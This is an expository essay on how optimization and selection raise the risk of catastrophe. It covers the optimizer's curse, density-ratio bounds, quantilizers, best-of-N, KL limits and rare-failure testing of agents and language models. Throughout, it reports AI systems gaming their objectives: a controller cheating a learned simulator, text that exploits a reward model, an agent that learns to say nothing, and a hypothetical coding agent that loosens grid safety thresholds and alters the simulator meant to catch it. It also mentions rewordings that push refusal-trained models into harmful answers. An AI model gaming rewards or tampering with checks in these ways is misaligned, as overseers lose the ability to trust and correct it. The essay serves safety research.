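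Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the highest reward among those whose measured risk is at most 0.001. Low-reward plans have a true risk of 0.0001. High-reward plans have twice the reward and a true risk of 0.01, ten times the limit. Each measured risk differs from the true risk by a random factor whose base-10 logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so about two measurements in three are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. A high-reward plan passes if its measured risk is at least ten times too low, an error of two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%.

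| Lucrative plans considered | Chance that the agent chooses one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

The measurements are equally accurate in every row. Only the number of plans the agent looks through changes, and when it looks through a thousand, it will almost certainly choose one ten times as dangerous as the rule allows.

A pass mark biases the measured gains of accepted changes, even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language-model system that keeps a proposed change if it improves a test score. Suppose a change lowers performance by an amount e, and the test has normal noise with standard deviation e. The test error averages zero over all trials, but it averages 1.53e in the 16% of trials where the change passes, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half of e.

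One might reply that the curse affects only the agent's expectations and not its decisions. Gelman (2026), in a post titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, and that the trouble lies in believing the estimate afterwards. *Valuing Winners* similarly expects the highest raw estimate to be a good guide for someone who cares only about picking the best option. This is a fair point when the agent only has to rank its options. A risk limit is different because it compares each estimate with a fixed number. An agent that underestimates a plan's risk by a factor of ten will carry out a plan that it should have rejected, even if it has ranked all its plans correctly. (Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best, are one way to weaken the effect.)

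### An agent that learned to cheat its simulator

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of an agent doing this to a learned simulator. In the video game they used, monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next. They used this network as a simulator, trained a small controller entirely inside it, and tested the controller in the real game.

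In some runs of early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead the agent into states unlike the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. The random games were the base distribution, and the simulator was accurate on them but inaccurate on the states the controller selected.

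Their remedy was to raise the simulator's "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are. The table gives mean scores with the reported spread. A player moving at random scores 210 in the real game, and the task counts as solved at 750.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
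| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At low temperature, the controller performs almost perfectly in the simulator but no better than random play in the real environment. Raising the temperature makes the simulator more random, so a trick that depends on one exact prediction becomes unreliable and the controller has to learn to dodge.

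The table's result at a temperature of 0.10 isn't evidence of exploitation, though, because the simulator was broken there and its monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did. The early experiments are stronger evidence of selection, because fireballs did occur and the controller learned to avoid them by impossible means.

The remedy also depends on tests in the real environment, which are dangerous when a failure could be catastrophic. The simulator scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could see that only by testing controllers in the real game, where dying does no harm.

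Other learning systems have found loopholes too. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by such systems and argue that newer models trained on internet-scale data still exploit badly specified objectives and constraints. They chose the anecdotes because they were interesting, so the collection shows that this happens in many settings but not how often.

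### Whether a correct risk estimate survives the agent's choice

A good reply to the optimizer's curse applies when the agent's risk figure for each plan is the probability of catastrophe given all the data the agent has. Because those data also determine the agent's choice, the chosen plan's probability of catastrophe is still the figure the agent had for it. If the agent accepts only plans with figures of at most 0.001, catastrophe follows at most one choice in a thousand on average, however many plans it searches.

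*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation. Each run drew the true effects of ten drugs from a standard normal distribution and measured each with an error of standard deviation 2. Senn examined a randomly chosen drug in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. In theory, the best estimate of a drug's true effect is one fifth of its measurement in both cases, and the simulated slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, respectively. The highest of ten measurements averages about 3.4, so the Bayesian estimate averages about 0.7, which matches the drug's average true effect even though the drug was selected for its high measurement.

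The robot with the bad map can use the same method. Suppose its wheels slip with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and it allows for a normally distributed map error with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 50²), or about 51 centimetres, so the robot stays 3.09 times that distance, or 1.58 metres, from the edge shown on the map. Its risk on one step is then 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps at the same cliff, the risk grows only to about 0.6%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the map error, which is the same at every step.

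All of this holds only if the agent's prior beliefs are right. If map errors really have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the robot at 1.58 metres has a risk of about 6% per step instead of 0.1%. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), a paper on clinical trials, makes the guarantee depend on the parameters actually following the assumed distribution. Senn shows how much this assumption can matter with an example in which a drug's measured effect is 3 and the others in its class average 1. The estimate of the drug's true effect is 2 if the drugs are unrelated draws from a known population, but about 1 if the class has 100 drugs that all have the same true effect. The measurements alone may not show which prior is correct.

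Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, questions the conventional view that Bayesians never need to adjust for selection. He considers data that an analyst observes only if they fall within a known set. Similarly, an agent that receives risk reports only for plans that passed someone else's screening can't treat those reports as unfiltered.

The risk figure must also account for everything that influences the agent's choice. In the earlier example, if there are 100 modest plans and 1,000 lucrative ones, a measured risk of 0.001 is equally far from both true values on the logarithmic scale. It therefore doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of plan, and the correct figure for a plan with that measurement is about 0.009. An estimator that uses the proportions but ignores pay would approve only plans measured below about 0.00027. This cutoff is much stricter than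 before, but the agent still picks the best-paid plan that passes. At least one lucrative plan passes 56% of the time, so the average risk of the chosen plan is 0.0056, more than five times the limit.

The estimator's figures were correct for a plan picked at random from those with a given measurement. But the agent also used pay to choose its plan, and in this example high pay is a perfect sign of danger. An estimator that took pay into account would give every lucrative plan a risk of 0.01, so the agent would reject them all.

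## Bounding how strongly a selector can favour bad states

Often nobody knows which features of a plan signal danger, as high pay did in the last example. Designers can still limit the risk by starting from a distribution under which catastrophes are rare and restricting how far the selector can depart from it.

### The density-ratio bound

Let μ be the base distribution and ν the distribution of states that the selector brings about. The density ratio κ is the smallest number such that ν(A) ≤ κμ(A) for every set of states A. A selector that makes some states ten times as likely as before, and none more than ten times, has κ = 10. For any such selector,

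ν(C) ≤ κ μ(C).

With discrete states the proof takes two lines, with each sum running over the states x in C:

ν(C) = Σ ν(x) = Σ [ν(x)/μ(x)] μ(x)

≤ κ Σ μ(x) = κ μ(C).

The proof does not depend on what the selector knows or wants. An adversary with perfect knowledge of C may reach the bound but can't exceed it. The proof also doesn't require a distance between states or a Lipschitz constant. It holds for any nonnegative cost, so the selector can raise the average cost by at most a factor of κ.

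In the earlier lorry example, the lorry drops the robot at a random point on a 100-metre stretch, of which the last 10 centimetres lie past the edge. If an adversary can choose only which metre the driver stops in, and the exact spot within that metre is random, then κ = 100. The adversary picks the last metre and the robot falls 10% of the time, exactly 100 times the base rate of 0.1%. If the adversary can choose the exact point, there is no finite κ, because a single point has probability 0 under the uniform distribution and no multiple of 0 equals 1.

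When every state has some positive probability, naming a state x gives κ = 1/μ(x), which is finite but can be enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for short texts that score highly on a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a response. The Llama 2 chat model would produce their best find with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸². A selector that always submits this text has κ = 10⁵⁸², and one that submits it 1% of the time still has κ = 10⁵⁸⁰. The bound is useful only for selectors that can't pick out individual states like this. (Some theorists of online learning assume adversaries with exactly this limitation.)

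### Best-of-N and quantilizers

Best-of-N selection draws N candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a common way to improve the answers of a language model. If a random draw scores at most as high as y with probability F(y), and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y), then Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the method selects y with probability

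F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

When no two candidates have the same score, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the base probability of y. For probabilities a and b, aᴺ − bᴺ equals (a − b) times a sum of N terms, none larger than 1. Taking a = F(y) and b = F⁻(y) shows that the selected probability is at most N times the base probability, so κ ≤ N.

A cruder argument gives the same risk bound however the selector chooses among the N candidates. The chosen candidate can lie in C only if at least one of the N draws does, which has probability at most Nμ(C). In the example of the agent choosing among lucrative plans, each plan had a 2.3% chance of passing, so the bound for ten plans is 23%, just above the actual 21%.

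The ratio can be much smaller than N. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where selection can at most double the better output's probability, however large N is.

A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of base actions, ranked by expected score. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea, and MIRI's announcement *New paper* summarizes her results. Restricting a distribution to a fraction q of its probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so κ = 1/q. Drawing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much.

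Among all selectors with a given κ, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. The cap limits how much probability each action can receive, so a selector maximizes its expected score by raising the top-scoring actions to the cap, one after another, until the probabilities add up to 1. It then uses exactly the top fraction q = 1/κ of the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-10 beats a fresh base draw at most 10/11 (91%) of the time. A quantilizer with the same cap of 10 beats a fresh draw 95% of the time if there are no ties.

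The designers don't need to know the base distribution exactly to use this rule. They could draw 10,000 actions from it and pick one at random from the ten with the highest scores. On average 10,000μ(C) of the draws are catastrophic, so even if all of them reach the top ten, the chance of picking one is at most 1,000μ(C). The cap is the same as for best-of-1,000, but this method takes ten times as many draws.

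### From one choice to many

The table gives the highest risk of catastrophe that each density ratio allows, assuming that the base rate is one in a billion per choice and that repeated choices are independent.

| Density ratio κ | One choice | 1,000 choices | 1 million choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
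| 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For small risks, only κ multiplied by the number of choices matters. A system that answers a million questions with κ = 1,000 has as much opportunity for disaster as one that answers a thousand with κ = 1 million. (Queries from many users have a similar effect, since the worst of them tends to get worse as their number grows.)

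The table also assumes that each choice has a base risk of one in a billion, whatever happened before. The risk can be much higher when a catastrophe builds up over several steps. Suppose it requires nine particular steps, each of which the base distribution takes with probability 1/10, so the base rate is again one in a billion. If each of these steps scores highest among the options at that point, an agent that draws from the top 10% at every step will take all nine with certainty. It makes each step 10 times as likely, and so makes the whole sequence a billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

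The remedy is to apply the quantilizer once, to complete plans, which limits the risk to one in 100 million when q = 0.1. The agent then optimizes much less, because it selects from the top 10% of plans once instead of making such a selection at every step.

### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Developers who train language models usually restrict them in a different way, through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model:

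KL(ν‖μ) = Σ ν(x) log[ν(x)/μ(x)].

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by how often the selector chooses each state. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the ratio is at most e⁵ (about 148) in every state, the KL divergence is at most 5 nats. But a small KL divergence does not cap the ratio, because the average can stay small while the ratio is huge in a few states.

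To find the worst case, write p for the base rate μ(C) and s for the selector's rate ν(C). Merging all states in C into one outcome and all other states into another can't increase the KL divergence, so

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(ν‖μ).

The two sides are equal when the selector raises the probability of every state in C by one common factor and lowers the probability of every other state by another. The largest possible s therefore solves the equation with 5 on the right. For p = 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.27, the first term is 0.27 × log(270,000,000) = 5.24 and the second is about −0.23, which add up to 5.01. A limit of 5 nats thus allows a catastrophe about 27% of the time, whereas a ratio cap of e⁵ allows a probability of at most 148 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 10 million.

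A limit on the average ratio itself, again weighted by the selector's choices, lies between the two. This average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If the average is at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives s ≤ √(Bp).

| Limit on the selector | Highest risk at a base rate of 10⁻⁹ | Highest risk at a base rate of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio at most 5 (KL) | 27% | 20% |
| Average ratio at most e⁵ (chi-squared) | 0.04% | 0.001% |
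| Every ratio at most e⁵ (κ) | 1.5 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 billion |

Making the base model a thousand times safer lowers the worst case under the KL limit only from 27% to 20%. The KL divergence a selector needs to favour bad states grows with the logarithm of their rarity, and log(1/p) rises only from 20.7 to 27.6.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how a reward-seeking agent could benefit from this. If the reward distribution under the base model is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards are not very rare, the agent can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the base model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. An agent that gets a reward above a million once in 10,000 tries raises its average reward by at least about 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002 nats, but makes those extreme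 outcomes 100 million times as likely. If they are errors in the reward model, the agent gains reward without doing anything useful. If some are catastrophes, the low KL divergence gives little assurance of safety.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. Using their best text 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They warn that future reward models may differ.

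A small KL divergence also doesn't imply a large κ. Beirami and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, which for n = 1,000 is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or 5.9 nats. With that bound alone, we could not rule out catastrophe nearly a third of the time. Because we also know that κ ≤ 1,000, we can bound the probability of catastrophe at one in a million.

Training with a KL penalty can produce a ratio cap. An agent that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from μ should, at the exact optimum, choose each y with probability proportional to μ(y)exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and M, no ratio exceeds exp(M/β), so M = 1 and β = 0.2 give a cap of e⁵. The cap depends on the agent reaching the optimum and on β staying fixed, so developers lose it if they keep adjusting β to hit a target KL divergence.

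*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a chi-squared penalty instead, which its algorithm applies by accepting or rejecting samples from the base model. Plain best-of-N can start to do worse as N grows because it picks up more of the reward model's errors. Beyond a certain N, the chi-squared version provably avoids this decline. By contrast, a limit on total variation distance (the most by which the two distributions' probabilities for any set can differ) gives almost no protection. With a 1% limit, the selector can cause a catastrophe 1% of the time even when the base distribution never does.

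### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

All these figures start from a low base rate, so they depend on having a trustworthy base distribution. Random behaviour is an obvious candidate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent for an electricity company. Getting even one change accepted, let alone blacking out the grid, would take considerable skill, which an agent acting at random lacks. A highly capable agent that minimizes recorded outages, however, might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator meant to catch such changes.

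But random behaviour almost never does anything useful either. If good actions have base probability u, a selector needs κ of about 1/u to choose them reliably, and the bound on its risk is then p/u. So catastrophes must be much rarer than good actions under the base distribution, not just rare in absolute terms. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* similarly finds that the best achievable reward depends on how well the base model covers good responses, however much computation one uses.

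Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent selecting from a safe but uninformed baseline can do better than that baseline on average, given a suitable proxy for the designers' preferences and a strong enough KL penalty. This holds even if the designers can communicate only a few bits about what they want. But the theorem only establishes that such a proxy and penalty exist, and the improvement may be very small.

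Human behaviour covers good actions far better. However, the usual substitute for a human is a model trained to imitate one, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution undermines the guarantee. Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to things people do, but does much less to stop it from giving a little probability to things people never do. Suppose the human never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in 10,000 times. The imitator would seem to imitate the human very well, but an agent with κ = 10,000 relative to the imitator could take the action every time, and its κ relative to the human would then be infinite.

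Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If describing the switch takes k extra bits, the variant has at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the original. Past data can't lower this factor, because both hypotheses predicted it equally well. With k = 20, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of about one in a million after the event. An agent with a ratio cap slightly above a million can then follow that policy with certainty, however well the human would have behaved.

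Cohen and colleagues also tested whether something similar happens in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, since an empty exchange counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little.

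The 10-nat agent moved partly in the same direction. Ten nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps silent in this way. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

Silence is harmless compared with a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test every step of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking policies having short descriptions, whereas silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward. Still, the experiment shows an agent finding a behaviour that its base model permits but that people would rarely, if ever, exhibit.

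As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the human assigns to it, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does, so a limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the human. People must be available to answer, although requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so it is a research proposal that developers cannot use yet.

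### A comparison with an optimizer limited to a few bits

Sceptics can point out that a quantilizer performs about as well as an ordinary optimizer that must write its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 30 bits when q is one in a billion.

A quantilizer and an optimizer limited to a few bits of output can each roughly match the other. Suppose the base distribution favours short descriptions, so that any n-bit strategy has probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit strategy is then probable enough that a quantilizer with q somewhat below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, take a fixed list of pseudorandom draws from the base distribution. Among the first few times 2ⁿ draws, at least one is almost certainly in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and an optimizer can specify its position in the list with little more than n bits. The sceptic concludes that if restricting an AI system's output to a few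 bits is an unsatisfactory way to control it, so is using a quantilizer.

Two selectors with equivalent scores can still carry very different risks. The optimizer always picks its best strategy, so if that strategy is catastrophic, the risk is 1. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ samples from the top fraction q of actions, so if the base rate of catastrophic actions is a thousand times smaller than q, the risk is at most 0.1%.

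The sceptic is right about base distributions that favour short descriptions. If a catastrophic strategy can be written in 25 bits, such a distribution gives it a probability of about one in 34 million, and a quantilizer with q of one in a billion has no useful guarantee. The ideal imitator of Cohen and colleagues has this weakness. Defending quantilizers therefore depends on a base distribution that gives simple but catastrophic strategies much less weight than they would get from their length alone.

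### Which payoffs the guarantee covers

The ratio bound on the probability of catastrophe needs no assumption about payoffs, because the catastrophe indicator is never negative. Designers also care about overall performance, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines which guarantees hold for it. The paper divides performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. The implicit reward is known only to average at least −k under the base distribution.

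Suppose the implicit reward never exceeds c. The shortfall, c minus the implicit reward, is then never negative and averages at most c + k. A quantilizer multiplies this average by at most 1/q, so its implicit reward averages at least c − (c + k)/q. If c = 0, meaning hidden effects can only be bad, the expected loss is at most k/q. With c = 1, k = 0 and q = 0.01, the expected loss can be as large as 99.

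This happens because hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harms in the average. If people take a precaution worth 1 unit 99% of the time and do something that causes 99 units of harm the other 1%, the average is zero and their behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose only the harmful actions. Carey proves that if the hidden effects have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they have a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, and quantilizers never do.

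*When to use quantilization* considers which of these cases is realistic. An AI system with a fully general task could do enormous good or enormous harm, so only imitation would be safe. For narrower tasks, quantilizing may be reasonable if being somewhat better than a human is enough, if the explicit reward and the human demonstrations together cover everything important, and if the system won't make rare, hugely beneficial actions even rarer. The explicit reward must also vary enough among common actions to make selection worthwhile.

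The experimental evidence is mixed. Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and reward maximizers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, all with misleading rewards. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three. They clearly beat the imitators only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule that the theorems describe.

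### Averaging over whatever a selector might pick

We can also bound κ without weakening the selector, by replacing the base distribution with a test distribution broad enough to cover the selector. If the test distribution gives every set at least a fraction a of the probability that the selector gives it, then κ ≤ 1/a relative to the test distribution.

*Online Learning 2*, which describes another idea of Taylor's, applies this to a learner that must choose among several policies (a bandit problem). During an exploration phase the learner may try dangerous policies, because the consequences are only simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. Each policy has a risk distribution, which is the distribution of inputs given that the policy causes a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know this distribution but has a guess that contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input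 at least *a* times its true probability under the risk distribution.

Suppose a policy fails on one input in a billion. Finding a failure with 99% probability by sampling ordinary inputs takes about 4.6 billion tests. If a = 0.01, each input drawn from the guess causes a failure with probability at least 1%, so 460 tests are enough. If failures were a thousand times rarer and a stayed the same, ordinary sampling would take a thousand times as many tests, but 460 draws from the guess would still be enough. The post proves a similar result for choosing a policy that balances reward against risk. There too, the number of samples depends on a, not on how small a risk the designers will tolerate.

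The guess is hard to obtain because it must contain a grain of truth for every policy under consideration. The post calls this set of requirements "very tricky to meet". A hidden trigger such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle would have practically no weight in any guess that testers could produce, so the value of a would be close to zero. The method also fails if an AI system can escape from the simulation during exploration, when failures are supposed to be harmless.

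The universal distribution from algorithmic information theory covers every computable selector at once. It gives each state a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the state. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that an algorithm's average running time under this distribution equals its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor.

Sorting illustrates their result. A simple version of the quicksort algorithm needs about 25 million comparisons for a randomly ordered list of a million items, but about 500 billion for a list that is already in order. Under the uniform distribution, ordered lists are so rare that they hardly affect the average. But an ordered list has a short description, so it has a substantial probability under the universal distribution. If that probability is 1/1,000 among lists of a million items, ordered lists alone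 contribute 500 million comparisons to the average.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any algorithm that always halts, a short program can try every input of length n and print the slowest one. Apart from n, this program has a fixed length of k bits, so the slowest input has a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵏ among inputs of length n. The average running time is therefore at least about 2⁻ᵏ times the worst, and it can't exceed the worst.

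The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. If a selector is a program of k bits, the universal distribution gives the state it picks a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵏ. A failure rate of one in a billion under this distribution therefore rules out failure against any selector of up to about 29 bits, however well it searches. Real search programs are much longer. Ruling out failure against a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) program in this way would require a failure rate below about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸. Testers would also have to approximate the universal distribution, because no program can compute it exactly, and an approximation might omit the states that a selector would find.

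The universal distribution would also be a poor base for a quantilizer. It gives weight to every simple way of causing a catastrophe, which helps tests reveal such actions, but a quantilizer needs a base that gives those actions almost no weight.

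## How search finds failures that random sampling misses

A low failure rate means that little of the base distribution lies in C, but it doesn't measure how close the other states are to C. When states have many coordinates, nearly all the states outside C can be close to it. A selector that can make small changes to an ordinary state may then quickly reach failures that random testing hardly ever hits.

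### Why rare failures can be close to most states

Take a state with many coordinates, such as the brightness values of an image, and add independent normal noise of width σ to each one. Suppose the noisy state lands in C with probability p. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives in its standard form, the probability that a noisy state lies within distance d of C is at least

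Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ).

The two are equal when C is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary then matters, and it is a single normally distributed number. The boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, and counting states within d of C amounts to moving the boundary d closer to the centre. The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other set with the same p has fewer states within d of it.

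Half of all noisy states lie within distance d of a failure when the expression equals 1/2. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, this gives Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ = 0, so d = −σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.001, d is 3.09σ. With 10,000 coordinates, the noise moves a state by about σ√10,000, or 100σ. So for half of the noisy states, the distance to the nearest failure is at most about 3% of the distance the noise moved them.

| Share of noisy states that fail | Half of noisy states are at most this far from a failure | 99.9% are at most this far |
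|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 5.42σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 6.18σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 7.84σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 9.09σ |

Making failures a million times rarer doesn't even double the distance.

Even a nearby failure is hard to hit by chance. If C is a half-space 3.09σ from the centre, a step of twice that length from the centre reaches it only if the step points within 60 degrees of the shortest path to C. In 10,000 dimensions, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ random directions are that close. A search that can calculate which direction raises the risk can move straight towards C.

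The inequality applies to noisy states, and the clean state at the centre may be much farther from failure. Suppose C contains every state more than 102.2σ from the centre. Noise carries the state that far about once in a thousand draws, so the smoothed risk at the centre is again 0.001. A typical noisy state is 100σ from the centre and only about 2.2σ from C, as the theorem requires. But the centre is 102.2σ from the nearest failure, so an adversary who can move the clean state by only 50σ can't cause a failure. The argument therefore applies to an adversary who makes a small change after the noise has acted, and doesn't show that an adversary who starts from a clean state will find a failure nearby.

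A smoothed risk of zero does not show that the centre is far from C, since C could be a single point right beside it. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary test data and are vulnerable only because of the geometry of the problem.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested whether real image classifiers look more like the half-space or the shell. For each test image, they found the noise width σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the picture in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. If the misclassified images formed a half-space, the nearest one would be 2.33σ from the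 clean picture, and most of the distances they found were close to that.

In one example with a noise width of 0.08, the classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 units from the original. The half-space model predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

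So these classifiers behave much more like the half-space, although the theorem doesn't require this. Ford and colleagues also report an exception in which training a classifier of handwritten digits to resist small attacks improved its resistance but left it only 78.2% accurate in noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier.

### Learning from agents that fail more often

Gradient search needs a result that changes gradually as the test conditions change. A test of a robot usually shows only whether it crashed, and when crashes are rare, nearly every test has the same result. Earlier versions of an agent in training fail far more often than the finished one, so in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on those failures to predict the probability of a crash from the starting conditions. To test the finished agent, they drew many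 starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

They tested five agents in each of two simulators. In the first, each agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. In the second, each agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell.

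| Median cost of finding one failure | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, episodes | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid, episodes | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. Even if its developers had run that many random tests, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing no failures.

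The search used only starting conditions that the base distribution can produce, so ordinary use would eventually have led to the same failures. Best-of-N selection can raise a failure rate at most N-fold, so the median speed-up of 3,100 on the humanoid means that the search screened at least about that many starting poses per run. Consulting the predictor takes far less compute than running the agent, so anyone else who had such a predictor, including an attacker, could find failures just as efficiently.

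A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. Replaying them caused no failures in the driving agents or in one humanoid agent. An agent can learn to handle the exact cases it has failed on and still fail on others.

Finding one failure doesn't tell a tester how common failures are. For that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws states from a distribution q that favours likely failures and then corrects for doing so. Each failure at state x counts as μ(x)/q(x) failures, so one that q makes ten times as likely counts as a tenth. The average is correct because

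Σ q(x) · [μ(x)/q(x)] = Σ μ(x) = μ(C),

where both sums run over the states x in C. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the researchers needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failure, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If q almost never draws some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and on rare occasions far too high. The approach also assumes that the ways weak agents fail are related to the ways the final agent fails. This is plausible for a clumsy humanoid, but less so for an AI system that fails only when it deliberately waits for an opportunity, because its weaker predecessors may never have had such a plan.

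### Rare outputs of language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a fixed query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this probability for 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per query, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For the other four models, the second percentage ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

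Importance sampling made these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained nothing harmful, so it doesn't directly test the method on the rarest outputs.

Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword each query in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. The rewordings often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's risk was about 1 in 8 million for the original query and 28% for the worst rewording. The average risk over the 25 rewordings is therefore at least 0.28/25, or 1.1%, which is more than 80,000 times the risk for the original query.

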